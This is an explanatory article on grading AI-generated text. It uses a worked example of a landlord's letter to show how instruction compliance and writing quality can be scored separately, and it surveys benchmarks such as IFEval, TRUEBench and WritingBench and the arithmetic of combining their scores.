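# Scoring Instruction Compliance and Quality Separately in AI-Generated Text

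## Compliance and quality as two separate measurements

Graders can judge text from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on both compliance and quality. Compliance, which most papers call instruction following, is whether the text does what the user asked. Quality is whether the text is a good example of its kind, regardless of what the user asked. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks report compliance and quality as separate numbers, and others merge them into one.

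A prompt usually contains both a request and constraints. The *request* is the task itself, such as writing a letter or summarising an article. A *constraint* is a condition the answer must meet, such as a length, a format, a required fact or a forbidden topic. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) build their test prompts by attaching one or more constraints to a task. They give the example of a recipe for tiramisu in which no word may occur twice. Almost any competent recipe would satisfy the request but break the constraint, because recipes repeat common words such as "the".

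*Explicit constraints* are stated in the prompt, while *implicit constraints* are unstated but required by the text's purpose, audience or setting. Park, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TRUEBench*, studied how people used an in-house assistant at Samsung and observed that instructions often carry unstated expectations about tone and language. *ImpRIF* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the model has to work out the missing condition from knowledge, logic or arithmetic. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated constraints, and even the best model passed just 48.3%. The models were acting as agents in simulated environments, so this figure is only a loose guide to how they would do on a writing task such as a letter.

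### The landlord's letter

Suppose a landlord types the following prompt.

> A plumber is coming on Tuesday 9 March to replace the main valve, and the whole building will have no water from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Write a letter to my tenants about it. Use at most 150 words, give the office number (555-0142), and don't mention the rent.

The request is for a letter about the shut-off, and the last sentence of the prompt contains three explicit constraints. Two more are implicit in the situation. The letter must state the date and hours so that tenants can prepare, and its tone must suit people the landlord is about to inconvenience. The prompt includes the date and hours only as background, with no instruction to repeat them.

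One model answers like this:

> Dear neighbours, Early next week our plumber will replace the valve that feeds the whole building, and your taps will run dry while he works. I know this is a nuisance, and I am sorry. Please fill a kettle and a couple of jugs beforehand. The old valve has caused every leak in the basement this winter, including the one that ruined Mr Hale's bicycle, and the new one should stop them. Thank you for bearing with us.

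Another answers like this:

> Dear tenants, we are sorry. For questions there is 555-0142. The valve is old and the plumber has a new one and the water, which the valve is for, will be off, and we know this is hard on you, from 9 a.m. until 1 p.m. when it comes back. Fill a kettle before that. The day is Tuesday 9 March. We are sorry about the valve and the water.

The first letter reads well and breaks two constraints. The second meets every constraint, and most landlords would be embarrassed to send it. (The first has also made up Mr Hale and his bicycle, which neither of the instruments below would catch. A landlord who cared about that would need another item on the list.)

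A *checklist* is a list of separately judged requirements written for one particular prompt. For this prompt it has five items.

| Checklist item | Constraint | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the letter 150 words or shorter? | explicit | yes | yes |
| Does it give the office number, 555-0142? | explicit | no | yes |
| Does it leave out the rent? | explicit | yes | yes |
| Does it state the date and the hours of the shut-off? | implicit | no | yes |
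| Does the tone suit people who are about to lose their water? | implicit | yes | yes |

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for this kind of grading, defines a checklist as a set of *n* yes/no questions and the pass rate as the number of "yes" answers divided by *n*. The pass rate is the simplest *compliance score*, and it gives the first letter 3/5, or 0.6, and the second letter 1. The questions can also be weighted, so that the score is the weight of the passed items divided by the total weight. If the landlord gives the date-and-hours item a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 each, the first letter's score drops to 3/7, about 0.43. Some designs allow *partial credit*, usually 0.5, for an item met only in part, as when a letter gives the date but not the hours. Others use an *all-or-nothing score*, under which the first letter fails.

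A *quality rubric* is a set of graded criteria that apply to all texts of the same kind. Nothing in the rubric below concerns water, so it would work equally well for a letter refusing a refund.

| Criterion | A letter that earns 5 | A letter that earns 1 | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The news comes first, then what the reader should do | The reader has to piece the message together | 5 | 1 |
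| Clarity | Every sentence makes sense at first reading | Most sentences need a second reading | 4 | 2 |
| Economy | A careful editor would cut nothing | Repetition and padding fill most of the page | 3 | 3 |

The *quality score* is the rating an answer receives on such a rubric, or from a judge of overall quality. If it is the plain mean of the three marks, the first letter gets 4 out of 5 and the second gets 2, even though the second does better on the checklist. A *combined score* is a single number computed from compliance and quality together, so how the two letters rank depends on the formula used.

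Many papers don't distinguish the terms as these tables do and use "rubric" for both instruments. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call any structured set of explicit criteria a rubric and sort rubrics by grain: holistic ones yield one overall judgment, analytic ones score several dimensions separately, and atomic ones break everything down into yes/no propositions. In their terms, the landlord's checklist is an atomic rubric and the scheme for business letters is an analytic one. For the reader of a benchmark, grain matters less than whether the criteria belong to one prompt or to a whole class of texts. In a medical example from *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), a criterion written for one prompt might require guidance on the dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg, while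 a general-purpose rubric would only require all relevant clinical facts.

The boundary between the checklist and the quality rubric isn't fixed either. Tone is on the checklist above because this letter goes to people with a grievance, but many business-letter rubrics also include tone, and using one of them here would make a brusque letter lose marks twice. Graders can also blur the boundary even when the criteria don't overlap. Someone annoyed by the missing date may mark the first letter down for clarity, although each of its sentences is clear. Psychologists call it a *halo effect* when a general impression of a text influences the marks on separate criteria.

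### Programs and judges

Checking the word limit takes no judgment. A *programmatic verifier*, a short computer program that checks whether an answer meets a constraint, can count the words and search for 555-0142, and it will get the same result every time. The ban on mentioning the rent is harder to check. A program that searches for the letters "rent" will wrongly flag "current" and "different", and one that searches for the whole word will miss a promise to take something off next month's payment. Dates are also harder to check because they come in a dozen formats, and nobody knows how to write a program that checks the tone.

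For items like these, evaluators use people or an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the checklist or rubric, and returns a verdict on each item or a score for each criterion. It costs far less than a person and can handle wording that no programmer anticipated. But it can make kinds of mistakes that a word counter can't, so its reliability has to be tested experimentally.

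Programs, judges or a mix of both can therefore score the checklist items. The quality rubric always needs a human or AI reader because it covers organisation and clarity.

### Two numbers or one

The most obvious reason to keep the scores separate is that they measure different things. Tenants who get the first letter won't know which day it is and will have no number to call to find out. Those who get the second will have filled their kettles but will think poorly of the management. Which is worse depends on what the letter is for, and if each letter got a single middling score, the landlord couldn't tell which problem to expect.

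Compliance and quality also diverge in real outputs. Pyatkin and colleagues reproduce an answer from a model that had learned to put too much weight on satisfying constraints. The prompt posed a problem about a flower shop's profits and also demanded at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted passages. The model repeated the required words over and over in bold type. Less extreme cases may be more informative, because nobody would notice them at a glance. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that quality collapsed under small bans, such as one on commas or on the word "the", even though the two models tested obeyed the bans in about 94% and 96% of their answers on average. Judged only by the automated compliance checks, both models performed well. In fiction, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues point out in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction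 Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) that a story can contain the protagonist, phrase and ending the user requested and still have poor pacing and no causal thread.

The two measurements also call for different graders. Anyone who can read can confirm that a letter includes a phone number, and a program can do it for free, but judging whether the letter is well organised takes some experience with letters. An evaluator who combines the tasks either pays an editor to check for phone numbers or relies on a grader who may not be qualified to judge the writing.

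The two letters also need different repairs. The landlord can fix the first in half a minute by adding two facts, but the second needs a complete rewrite. Similarly, a model that misses constraints probably needs different training data from one that writes badly, and a developer can't tell from a drop in a combined score which problem the model has.

Many people who use scores, however, need a ranking. A company buying access to a model will choose one. A leaderboard, the public table of a benchmark's results, has to sort by some column. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards answers that earn a higher reward, the reward for each answer must usually be a single number. Pyatkin and colleagues wanted their model to obey constraints without neglecting the task, so they had to combine a rating of the whole answer with the constraint checks in one reward.

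A benchmark can report a combined score alongside its components. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business decisions, grades every answer on a shared rubric of five attributes and on a task-specific checklist, combines the two into a "Solve Rate", and reports all three figures. Singh and colleagues also report a composite with its components. Press releases, however, tend to give only the combined score. Readers then cannot tell how it weighs a compliance failure, such as a missing phone number, against a quality flaw, such as a clumsy paragraph.

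### From a single rating to a list of questions

LLM judges came into wide use in 2023, mainly to give overall ratings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions with follow-ups. The prompt for grading a single answer asks for one rating from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But the humans were also voting on overall preference, so the agreement does not show that either GPT-4 or the humans distinguished compliance from quality. One MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The rewrite received a single rating for both how well it followed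 that rule and how engaging it was. A few months later, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that measures only compliance. Zhou, Lu and colleagues considered the standard for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" unclear, so they included only constraints that a short program can check: 25 types across 541 prompts. A simple text match can still fail a compliant answer, for example if a model puts a required postscript in bold, so the benchmark also has a looser score that strips such formatting first. IFEval's programs ignore everything else about the answer. One sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, but the program checks only whether the reply is under 487 words, so a reply naming the wrong builder would pass. The benchmark became very popular, and by 2025 Pyatkin and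 colleagues described it as saturated, with even some very small models scoring above 80%.

Checklists fall between these two. In *FollowBench*, first released in October 2023 and revised in 2024, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that existing benchmarks judged the quality of responses and neglected the constraints in the instructions. They built their 820 instructions by adding one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, a plain question about how US states got their names is repeated with a request to answer in the style of Shakespeare, and then in the style of Shakespeare with a touch of humour. Programs grade the closed-ended tasks. For open-ended ones, an LLM judge sees how the instruction grew and answers yes or no for each constraint, which made it possible to grade style again. In January 2024, *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) split 500 instructions into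 2,250 yes/no questions. A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, with a two-sentence summary at the end, becomes eight questions, and if even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is "no". On a sample of 50 instructions, three experts agreed better about which of two models had done the job when they used these questions than when they gave marks from 1 to 5 (a kappa of 0.53 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). The questions mainly cover what the instructions state explicitly, so the landlord's letter would have had three constraint items and nothing about the date. Park and colleagues later had annotators write down the unstated conditions as well, partly by looking at how various models' answers fell short of what a user would accept.

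## How benchmarks write the checklist and the quality rubric

Every prompt needs its own checklist, so benchmark designers put most of their effort into writing checklists. Their published guidelines disagree about what a checklist may include, and this affects compliance scores because a score can only reflect failures that the checklist covers.

### From prompt to checklist

A checklist can start with what the user stated. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tests how well LLM judges detect violations, which requires a dependable checklist for each of its 842 instructions. A language model drafted each checklist unless an existing benchmark supplied one, and people then corrected the checklists. Under the guidelines, every directive in the prompt counts as a constraint, including the basic task, but background knowledge, reference texts and examples do not.

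For the landlord's prompt, this gives four items: the answer is a letter to the tenants about the shut-off, has at most 150 words, gives the office number, and leaves out the rent. Almost any answer passes the item about the basic task, so including it raises scores slightly. The first letter meets three of the four items (0.75), but only two of the three explicit constraints (0.67).

The date and hours of the shut-off aren't on this list, because the landlord mentioned them only as background. Adding them would conflict with another rule. Wen and colleagues treat a "fabricated" constraint, meaning one that does not appear in the prompt, as an error as serious as an omitted one. This keeps models from losing marks over something nobody asked for, but it also means the first letter loses no marks for its worst fault.

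Park and colleagues tested their checklists for such faults. More than 40 annotators wrote prompts modelled on real office use and only then listed the constraints, each as a single pass-or-fail condition. Four models answered every prompt, and OpenAI's o3 marked the answers against the draft list. If o3 passed an answer the annotators would have rejected, they clarified an item or added a missing one. If o3 failed a good answer, they loosened or deleted the item responsible.

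In one of their examples, a user wants an abbreviation for a "Service-agnostic Pipeline for Engineering, Collecting, Training, and Retrieving Everything". The initials spell SPECTRE, but the model Qwen2.5-32B proposed "Universal Pipeline for ECTRE". This is shorter than the original and in the same language, so it passes two of the three items. It fails the other, which requires every letter of the short form to occur in the full name, because the full name has no "u". The user never stated that condition, but it is part of what "abbreviation" means. (The item captures the idea only crudely. A random jumble of letters from the full name would pass it too.)

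Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, also wanted unstated requirements on their lists, but they forbade annotators to look at any answers while writing them. Annotators had to work out from the prompt alone that, for example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. The ban keeps them from tailoring the list to an answer they like. Reading answers first, as Park's team did, catches failures nobody would foresee, but the list then partly reflects the tendencies of four particular models and of o3, which is also the benchmark's official judge.

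Designers mostly agree that each item should be atomic. Zhang's team allows exactly one constraint per yes/no item, with two to ten items per prompt. Wen's team adds that each item must make sense without the others and that constraints which depend on one another should be merged. Splitting items more finely changes the weights. The landlord's checklist has one item for the date and the hours together, so a letter that gives the date but not the hours fails that item and scores 4/5 if the rest is right. With separate items for date and hours, the same letter scores 5/6, much like partial credit. But a letter that gives neither drops from 4/5 to 4/6, because the split also gives the shut-off details more weight.

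Duplicate items also shift the weights, and less visibly, so Wen and colleagues let each portion of the prompt appear in at most one constraint. By contrast, one of the prompts Zhang and colleagues use to have models write checklists includes an example with duplicates. In it, a user wants five concise bullet points on the benefits of hydration, in a professional tone and without brand names. The sample checklist tests whether there are exactly five points, then lists "fewer or more than 5 points" again as a pitfall. It also tests the topic and the ban on brands twice each. If the score were the share of the nine items passed, an answer with six bullet points would get 7/9, while one that ignored the request for bullet points would get 8/9.

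Under the all-or-nothing score that Park's team uses, duplicate items do no harm, since failing twice is no worse than failing once, but careless wording still does. In one TRUEBench prompt, the user asks for a report for amateur climbers "within 1,200 characters", but the checklist item reads "approximately 1,200 characters". A report of 1,230 characters would break the user's limit but pass the item. Another item on the same list is whether the content meets the specified "conditions", which include the length limit. The judge passed the answer on that item but failed it on length. Wen's guidelines list both vague items and incorrect paraphrase among the errors that a reviewer should correct.

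In TRUEBench, DeepSeek-R1 checked every checklist for *correctness* (no errors or contradictions), *minimality* (nothing superfluous) and *sufficiency* (no stated or unstated requirement missing). Annotators then fixed the problems they agreed were real, and the cycle repeated until they found no more. Park and colleagues also tested how well o3 could predict which lists the annotators would change, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed defects and false alarms. With all three checks in its instructions, o3 scored 0.61, compared with 0.33 with none. It scored 0.50 with sufficiency alone and 0.18 with correctness alone. Looking for missing requirements was therefore the most useful check, but even with all three, o3 wasn't accurate enough to replace the annotators.

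To check whether the finished checklists capture what people care about, a test had three evaluators who hadn't seen them judge 150 answers as acceptable or not. Verdicts based on the checklists agreed with the evaluators' at a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for a single rating from 1 to 10 and 0.43 when the judge used the same constraints to give a mark from 1 to 5. These gaps are small for 150 answers, and none of the methods agreed closely with the evaluators.

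### What models leave out when they write the list

All this human labour is expensive, so many evaluators have a language model write the checklist and use it unedited. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this weakens evaluation. They assembled 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already picked the better answer. They kept hard pairs, such as those where the worse answer was at least 50% longer than the better one, more neatly formatted, or more confident in tone. Nine expert annotators worked on the "rubrics", which are really checklists. Two annotators each wrote a list independently, and a senior reviewer merged the two.

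Each judge then picked the better answer in every pair under three conditions: with no checklist, with a checklist it had written itself, and with the human-written one. The judge and the procedure for applying a checklist stayed the same, so the difference between the last two conditions comes from the checklist. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human preference.

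| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Human checklist | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

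Guessing would score 50%. Without a checklist, two judges scored below that, presumably because the worse answers had been chosen to look good. The human checklist raised most judges' accuracy by about 27 points, and stronger models gained nearly as much as weak ones. Sampling more checklists did not help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number it sampled rose from 4 to 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from each human list, far above its 58.0% with its own full list.

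The errors come mainly from the checklists themselves rather than from how models apply them. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with human-written checklists but only 61% of the time with checklists written by Gemini. A model using the human-written checklists scored 83% on the same sample, better than people using Gemini's.

Zhang's team compared five methods for generating checklists and found that the generated lists contained between 26% and 54% of the items on the human lists. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing on the human lists. The paper calls these unmatched items hallucinations, which is harsh because they can include sensible requirements that the annotators didn't happen to choose. An item counts as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one.

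In one case study, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to the format of another database, MongoDB, and wants it to "handle all the cases". The human-written checklist requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic and which cases it covers. The model-written checklist requires specific software libraries that the user never mentioned and includes "all the cases" as a literal requirement, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to be complete. In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written checklist covers the arithmetic instead, which rewards an answer that assumed 3%.

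In both cases, the missing item is an unstated requirement that depends on noticing a problem with the prompt. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models check explicit instructions well but struggle to work out implicit rules. The 27-point gap doesn't measure that weakness alone, though, because the accuracy figures don't separate pairs that depend on stated requirements from pairs that depend on unstated ones. The hard pairs probably also make the gap larger than it would be on everyday prompts. Still, a benchmark that relies on unreviewed checklists from a model is likely to give good compliance scores to answers like the landlord's first letter, which hides the failure even before compliance and quality are combined.

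The differences between using the model's own checklists and the human ones were largest in safety. With one method, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own checklists and in 91.3% using the human ones. The human checklists for safety often require a refusal, such as when a user asks for fetishistic content about a real celebrity. In those cases an answer meets the checklist by declining the request, so a high score doesn't mean that the user got what they asked for.

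### Three arrangements and their results tables

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score compliance and quality separately in *R2-Write*, which trains models to reflect on and revise their own drafts. They have Claude 4.5 Sonnet write two sets of criteria for every writing task. The query-specific set usually has five to ten key points, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0, which are averaged into a score from 0 to 1. Half marks are needed because Claude is told to combine related points rather than split them into atomic items. The general set has six to eight criteria, such as clarity, depth and insight, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Although this set is called general, Claude selects and words its criteria to suit each task.

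Scoring key points and general quality separately shows how judges differ on each. When three LLM judges marked the same 100 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest average on the key points (0.89, against 0.82 from GPT-5 and 0.81 from DeepSeek-V3.1) and the lowest on general quality (7.05, against 7.35 and 7.25). If Liu and colleagues had averaged the two scores on one scale, Gemini would have looked slightly lenient overall, and its stricter marking of quality would have been hidden. Separate scores also allow separate targets. The revision process aims to cover every key point, for a score of 1.0, but accepts 8 out of 10 for quality.

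Liu's team uses the two instruments to construct training data and guide the reward, and even there adds the scores together to select difficult tasks. The main results compare the trained models on outside benchmarks instead, so they show that a model improved on those benchmarks, but not how many key points it now covers or how it scores on general quality.

One of those outside benchmarks mixes the two kinds of criteria from the start. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues have Claude 3.7 write five criteria for each of 1,000 writing tasks, and people review the criteria. They may concern the requested format, the use of supplied documents, the strength of an argument or anything else relevant to the task. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the mean of the five is its overall score. This design is meant to cover what fixed criteria such as fluency and coherence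 miss, such as whether a legal opinion cites the right clauses. Judgments based on the task-specific criteria agreed with human judgments 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two sets of fixed criteria.

To recover some of the detail, two annotators labelled every criterion as concerning style, format, length or none of these. The results table has two columns for each requirement. For style, the first column averages all five criteria of every task that has a style criterion, and the second averages only the criteria labelled as style. GPT-4o scores 6.9 in the first column and 8.0 in the second. The 6.9 is an overall score on a subset of the tasks, so it is close to GPT-4o's overall score of 6.8 and does not measure how well the model handles style.

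The narrower columns give something like a compliance score for three kinds of constraint. On length, for example, GPT-4o scores 6.8 and Claude 3.7 scores 8.1. But readers can't tell from a 6.8 how often answers kept within the limit, and constraints on content have no column. They are labelled "none", as are the quality criteria.

Quality can't be worked out by subtracting the style scores either, because the table doesn't give the number of style criteria per task. If one of the five criteria in each style task concerned style, GPT-4o's other four would average (5 × 6.9 − 8.0) / 4, or about 6.6. If two did, the other three would average (5 × 6.9 − 2 × 8.0) / 3, or about 6.2. The remainder would still include criteria for format, length and content.

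Benchmarks for "deep research", in which a model writes a long report from many sources, often use a third arrangement, making instruction following one of several dimensions of quality. Liu and colleagues report results on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, with an overall score and separate scores for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. The separate scores let readers see when compliance falls even though the overall score rises. After ordinary reinforcement learning, without the reflection method, the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 38.11 to 39.74 overall. Its comprehensiveness and depth each rose by about 4 points, but instruction following fell from 43.66 to 41.22 and readability from 42.33 to 39.68.

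The weights are harder to recover. In eight of the eleven rows of that table, the overall score is the plain mean of the four dimensions, so instruction following counts for a quarter. In the other three, it is 0.5 to 0.8 points below the mean. One of these is the row for Qwen3-4B before training, which lists an overall score of 38.11 although its four scores average 38.93. Using plain means, the gain from training is 0.81 points instead of 1.63. The table doesn't show whether different weights or something else explains the discrepancy. Readers also can't see which instructions a report broke, or whether leaving out a section the user requested lowered the comprehensiveness score as well as the instruction-following score.

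### Which list a warm tone belongs on

That last uncertainty affects all three arrangements. Suppose the landlord had added "use a warm tone". Wen's team would put this on the checklist, since it is a stated directive and their constraint taxonomy has a style category that includes tone and emotion. (Their judges found such constraints harder to verify than objective ones.) Many business-letter rubrics also cover tone, so a brusque letter could lose marks on both the checklist and the rubric.

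Suppose the landlord's five-item checklist already has an item for tone, and tone is also added as a fourth criterion to the quality rubric. A brusque letter that is otherwise perfect gets 4/5 for compliance. Its quality scores are 5, 5, 5 and 1, a mean of 4 out of 5, so compliance and quality average 0.8 on a common scale. A perfectly written letter that lacks the phone number also gets 4/5 for compliance but full marks for quality, so its average is 0.9. Bad tone therefore lowers the average by twice as much as a missing phone number, although nobody chose that weighting.

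Double counting is a problem even if nobody combines the scores. When the same feature appears on both the checklist and the quality rubric, the two scores will tend to rise and fall together, however carefully the grader marks each item. A researcher could mistake this correlation for a halo effect, or for evidence that models that follow instructions also write better.

Stated constraints, such as a request for a warm tone, are the easier case because everyone can see that the user asked for them. An implicit constraint may just be a quality criterion under another name. Park and colleagues point to a translation task on which an answer could meet every explicit constraint and still get the meaning wrong. In the same sentence, they call accuracy both one of the user's "unstated quality expectations" and an implicit constraint. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how necessary each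 checklist item was, the second-highest grade went to items that the user hadn't stated but that were "a standard requirement for high quality" in the context. R2-Write's instructions for query-specific criteria list originality and suitability for the audience as examples of implicit requirements, and its menu of general criteria includes similar qualities, creativity and fit to the audience.

Asking whether an item applies to one prompt or to every text of its kind is enough to classify some items. Accuracy matters in all translations, so it belongs on a quality rubric, regardless of what Park's team calls it. But many items are harder to classify. Zhang's team gives the example of explaining blockchain to one's grandparents, which calls for avoiding jargon even though the prompt doesn't mention it. "Avoids jargon" looks like a checklist item, but it is also the general criterion "suits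 its audience" applied to grandparents.

There is a good argument for putting such items on the checklist. Park's team uses all-or-nothing scoring because a single failure can make a piece of work unusable, and a mistranslated contract is unusable whether the fault is called one of compliance or quality. Averaging could also hide a low mark for accuracy behind high marks for fluency. But this argument doesn't limit which quality items go on the checklist, and with enough of them the checklist becomes a second quality rubric with yes/no answers. For example, every landlord expects a letter that tenants can understand at first reading. If an annotator lists that as an implicit constraint, the second letter fails the checklist, and its compliance score no longer shows that it did everything the landlord asked.

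Designers have found several partial remedies. Wen's rule that every item must come from the prompt keeps most quality criteria off the checklist, but it also excludes the date and the hours. Park's minimality check has some of the same effect because it removes items about inessential content. The sample prompt with the hydration example has an optional tier for style and quality, where failing an item makes an answer worse without making it "an outright failure". This keeps the information, but whoever assigns the tiers has to decide where the boundary is. The example puts conciseness under the core task and tests the professional tone only as a pitfall.

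Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule to classify the revisions that improved their model's drafts. A change counts as aligning the draft with requirements if it brings the draft closer to the user's explicit instructions, and as quality if it improves the tone or adds detail the user didn't ask for. On WritingBench tasks, 10.5% of the helpful revisions aligned the draft with requirements, 69.6% improved quality, and the rest corrected facts and logic. Under this rule, a warm tone counts as quality unless the landlord asked for it. Adding the date of the shut-off would also count as quality, so the rule would at least cover it, though that category seems wrong for the fact the tenants most need.

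Researchers can also control the answers instead of the criteria. For each instruction, Wen and colleagues took all the answers from a single model, so that they would be about equally well written. They kept a pair for ranking only if one answer did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs, including those that differed noticeably in writing quality, and kept 71.2%. The remaining pairs test fairly cleanly whether a judge can recognise better compliance when quality is roughly equal. This method suits testing judges, because researchers can choose which answers to show them, but a benchmark that ranks models has to grade whatever the models write, including well-written answers that miss a requirement.

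## What happens when scores are averaged, multiplied or given a threshold

After grading, a benchmark needs a rule for combining the marks on individual items into a compliance score, and often a second rule for combining that score with a quality score. Both rules discard information. Simple arithmetic shows what is lost, regardless of the models or graders.

### From items to a compliance score

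With half marks allowed, the weighted pass rate becomes a weighted mean. If an answer earns a mark *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of *n* items, and each item has a weight *w*, then

> compliance score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Take a checklist of ten items with equal weights. An answer that fully meets eight items and half meets the other two scores (8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.9. An answer that fully meets nine and misses the tenth also scores 0.9. So a report with two thin sections can get the same score as a report with no budget at all. Unequal weights help if the designer guessed correctly what would matter. With a weight of 3 on the budget, the report without one drops to 9/12, or 0.75, while the report with two thin sections elsewhere gets 11/12, about 0.92. (All of this assumes that graders award half marks consistently.)

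An all-or-nothing score gives zero to any answer that misses an item, so it can be far lower than the mean. Suppose a model meets each of ten items 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its mean score is 0.95, but only about 60% of its answers (0.95¹⁰) meet all ten.

In practice, missed instructions are seldom independent of each other. When each answer has ten instructions, a mean compliance score of 0.95 can describe very different results. If the misses all fall in the same answers, 95% of answers are perfect and the other 5% follow none of the instructions. If no answer contains more than one miss, only 50% are perfect. A user who needs every instruction followed therefore can't tell from the mean whether to expect success half the time or nearly always.

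The all-or-nothing score depends heavily on the number of requirements. If each requirement has a 95% chance of being met and misses are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is 77% with five requirements, 36% with twenty and under 2% with eighty. The score is also zero for an answer with one stray comma, the same as for an answer that ignores the prompt.

In IFEval, Zhou and colleagues report both *prompt-level accuracy*, the share of prompts on which the answer follows every instruction, and *instruction-level accuracy*, the share of all instructions that the answers follow. In 2023, under strict matching, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on prompts and 83.57% on instructions, while Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43.07% and 55.76%. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) counts 834 instructions in the 541 prompts, which means GPT-4 missed 137 instructions across 125 prompts. At least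 113 of those prompts had just one miss. Misses had little room to cluster because the average prompt has only about 1.5 instructions. On longer checklists, the two accuracies can differ much more.

Prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy can also show different gains for the same improvement, so the size of the gain in a paper that reports only one depends on which it uses. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* compares ways of training a model to predict several tokens (word fragments) at once. One of them beat ordinary training by 2.22 points at the prompt level but by only 0.96 at the instruction level. The model got 12 more prompts entirely right while following only 8 more instructions, so its remaining misses were concentrated in fewer prompts. A difference this small, from one run per method, may be chance.

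Some papers merge prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy into one score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of IFEval's four accuracies, which cover both levels under strict and loose matching. For GPT-4 in 2023, that average would be 81.3%, which is neither the share of prompts it fully followed nor the share of instructions it followed.

### Four ways to join compliance and quality

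Now suppose each model has an average compliance score and an average quality score, both from 0 to 1. Model A writes well but misses many constraints, model B writes poorly but meets most of them, and model C is middling at both. The table shows their scores under four rules. The gate gives a model its quality score if its compliance is at least 0.8, and zero otherwise.

| Model | Compliance | Quality | Equal-weight mean | Product | Minimum | Gate at 0.8 |
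|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0 |

The mean is the same for every model, because a shortfall of 0.15 on one score cancels a surplus of 0.15 on the other. The product and the minimum both rank C first, the product only narrowly, but they still tie A with B. They separate models with unbalanced scores from balanced ones without showing which score is higher. The minimum also does not depend on the higher score, so a model with 0.60 on both would tie with A.

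The gate is the only one of the four methods that separates A from B. It ties A with C, though C misses the threshold by 0.05 and A by 0.20. Above the threshold it ignores compliance, so a model's compliance could fall from 1.00 to 0.80 without lowering its score. The ranking is also very sensitive to the threshold, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 would move C from joint last to first, with 0.75 against B's 0.60.

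Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking. If compliance counts for 70% of a weighted mean, B gets 0.81, C 0.75 and A 0.69. If it counts for 30%, A gets 0.81, C 0.75 and B 0.69. C always scores 0.75 and can at best tie for first, so an evaluator who wants a model without serious weaknesses can't express that preference by adjusting the weights.

The stated weights can also mislead readers about how much each score affects a ranking. Suppose the models on a leaderboard range from 0.90 to 0.95 in compliance and from 0.40 to 0.80 in quality. With equal weights, differences in compliance can change a model's mean score by at most 0.025, while differences in quality can change it by as much as 0.20, so the models are ranked almost entirely by quality.

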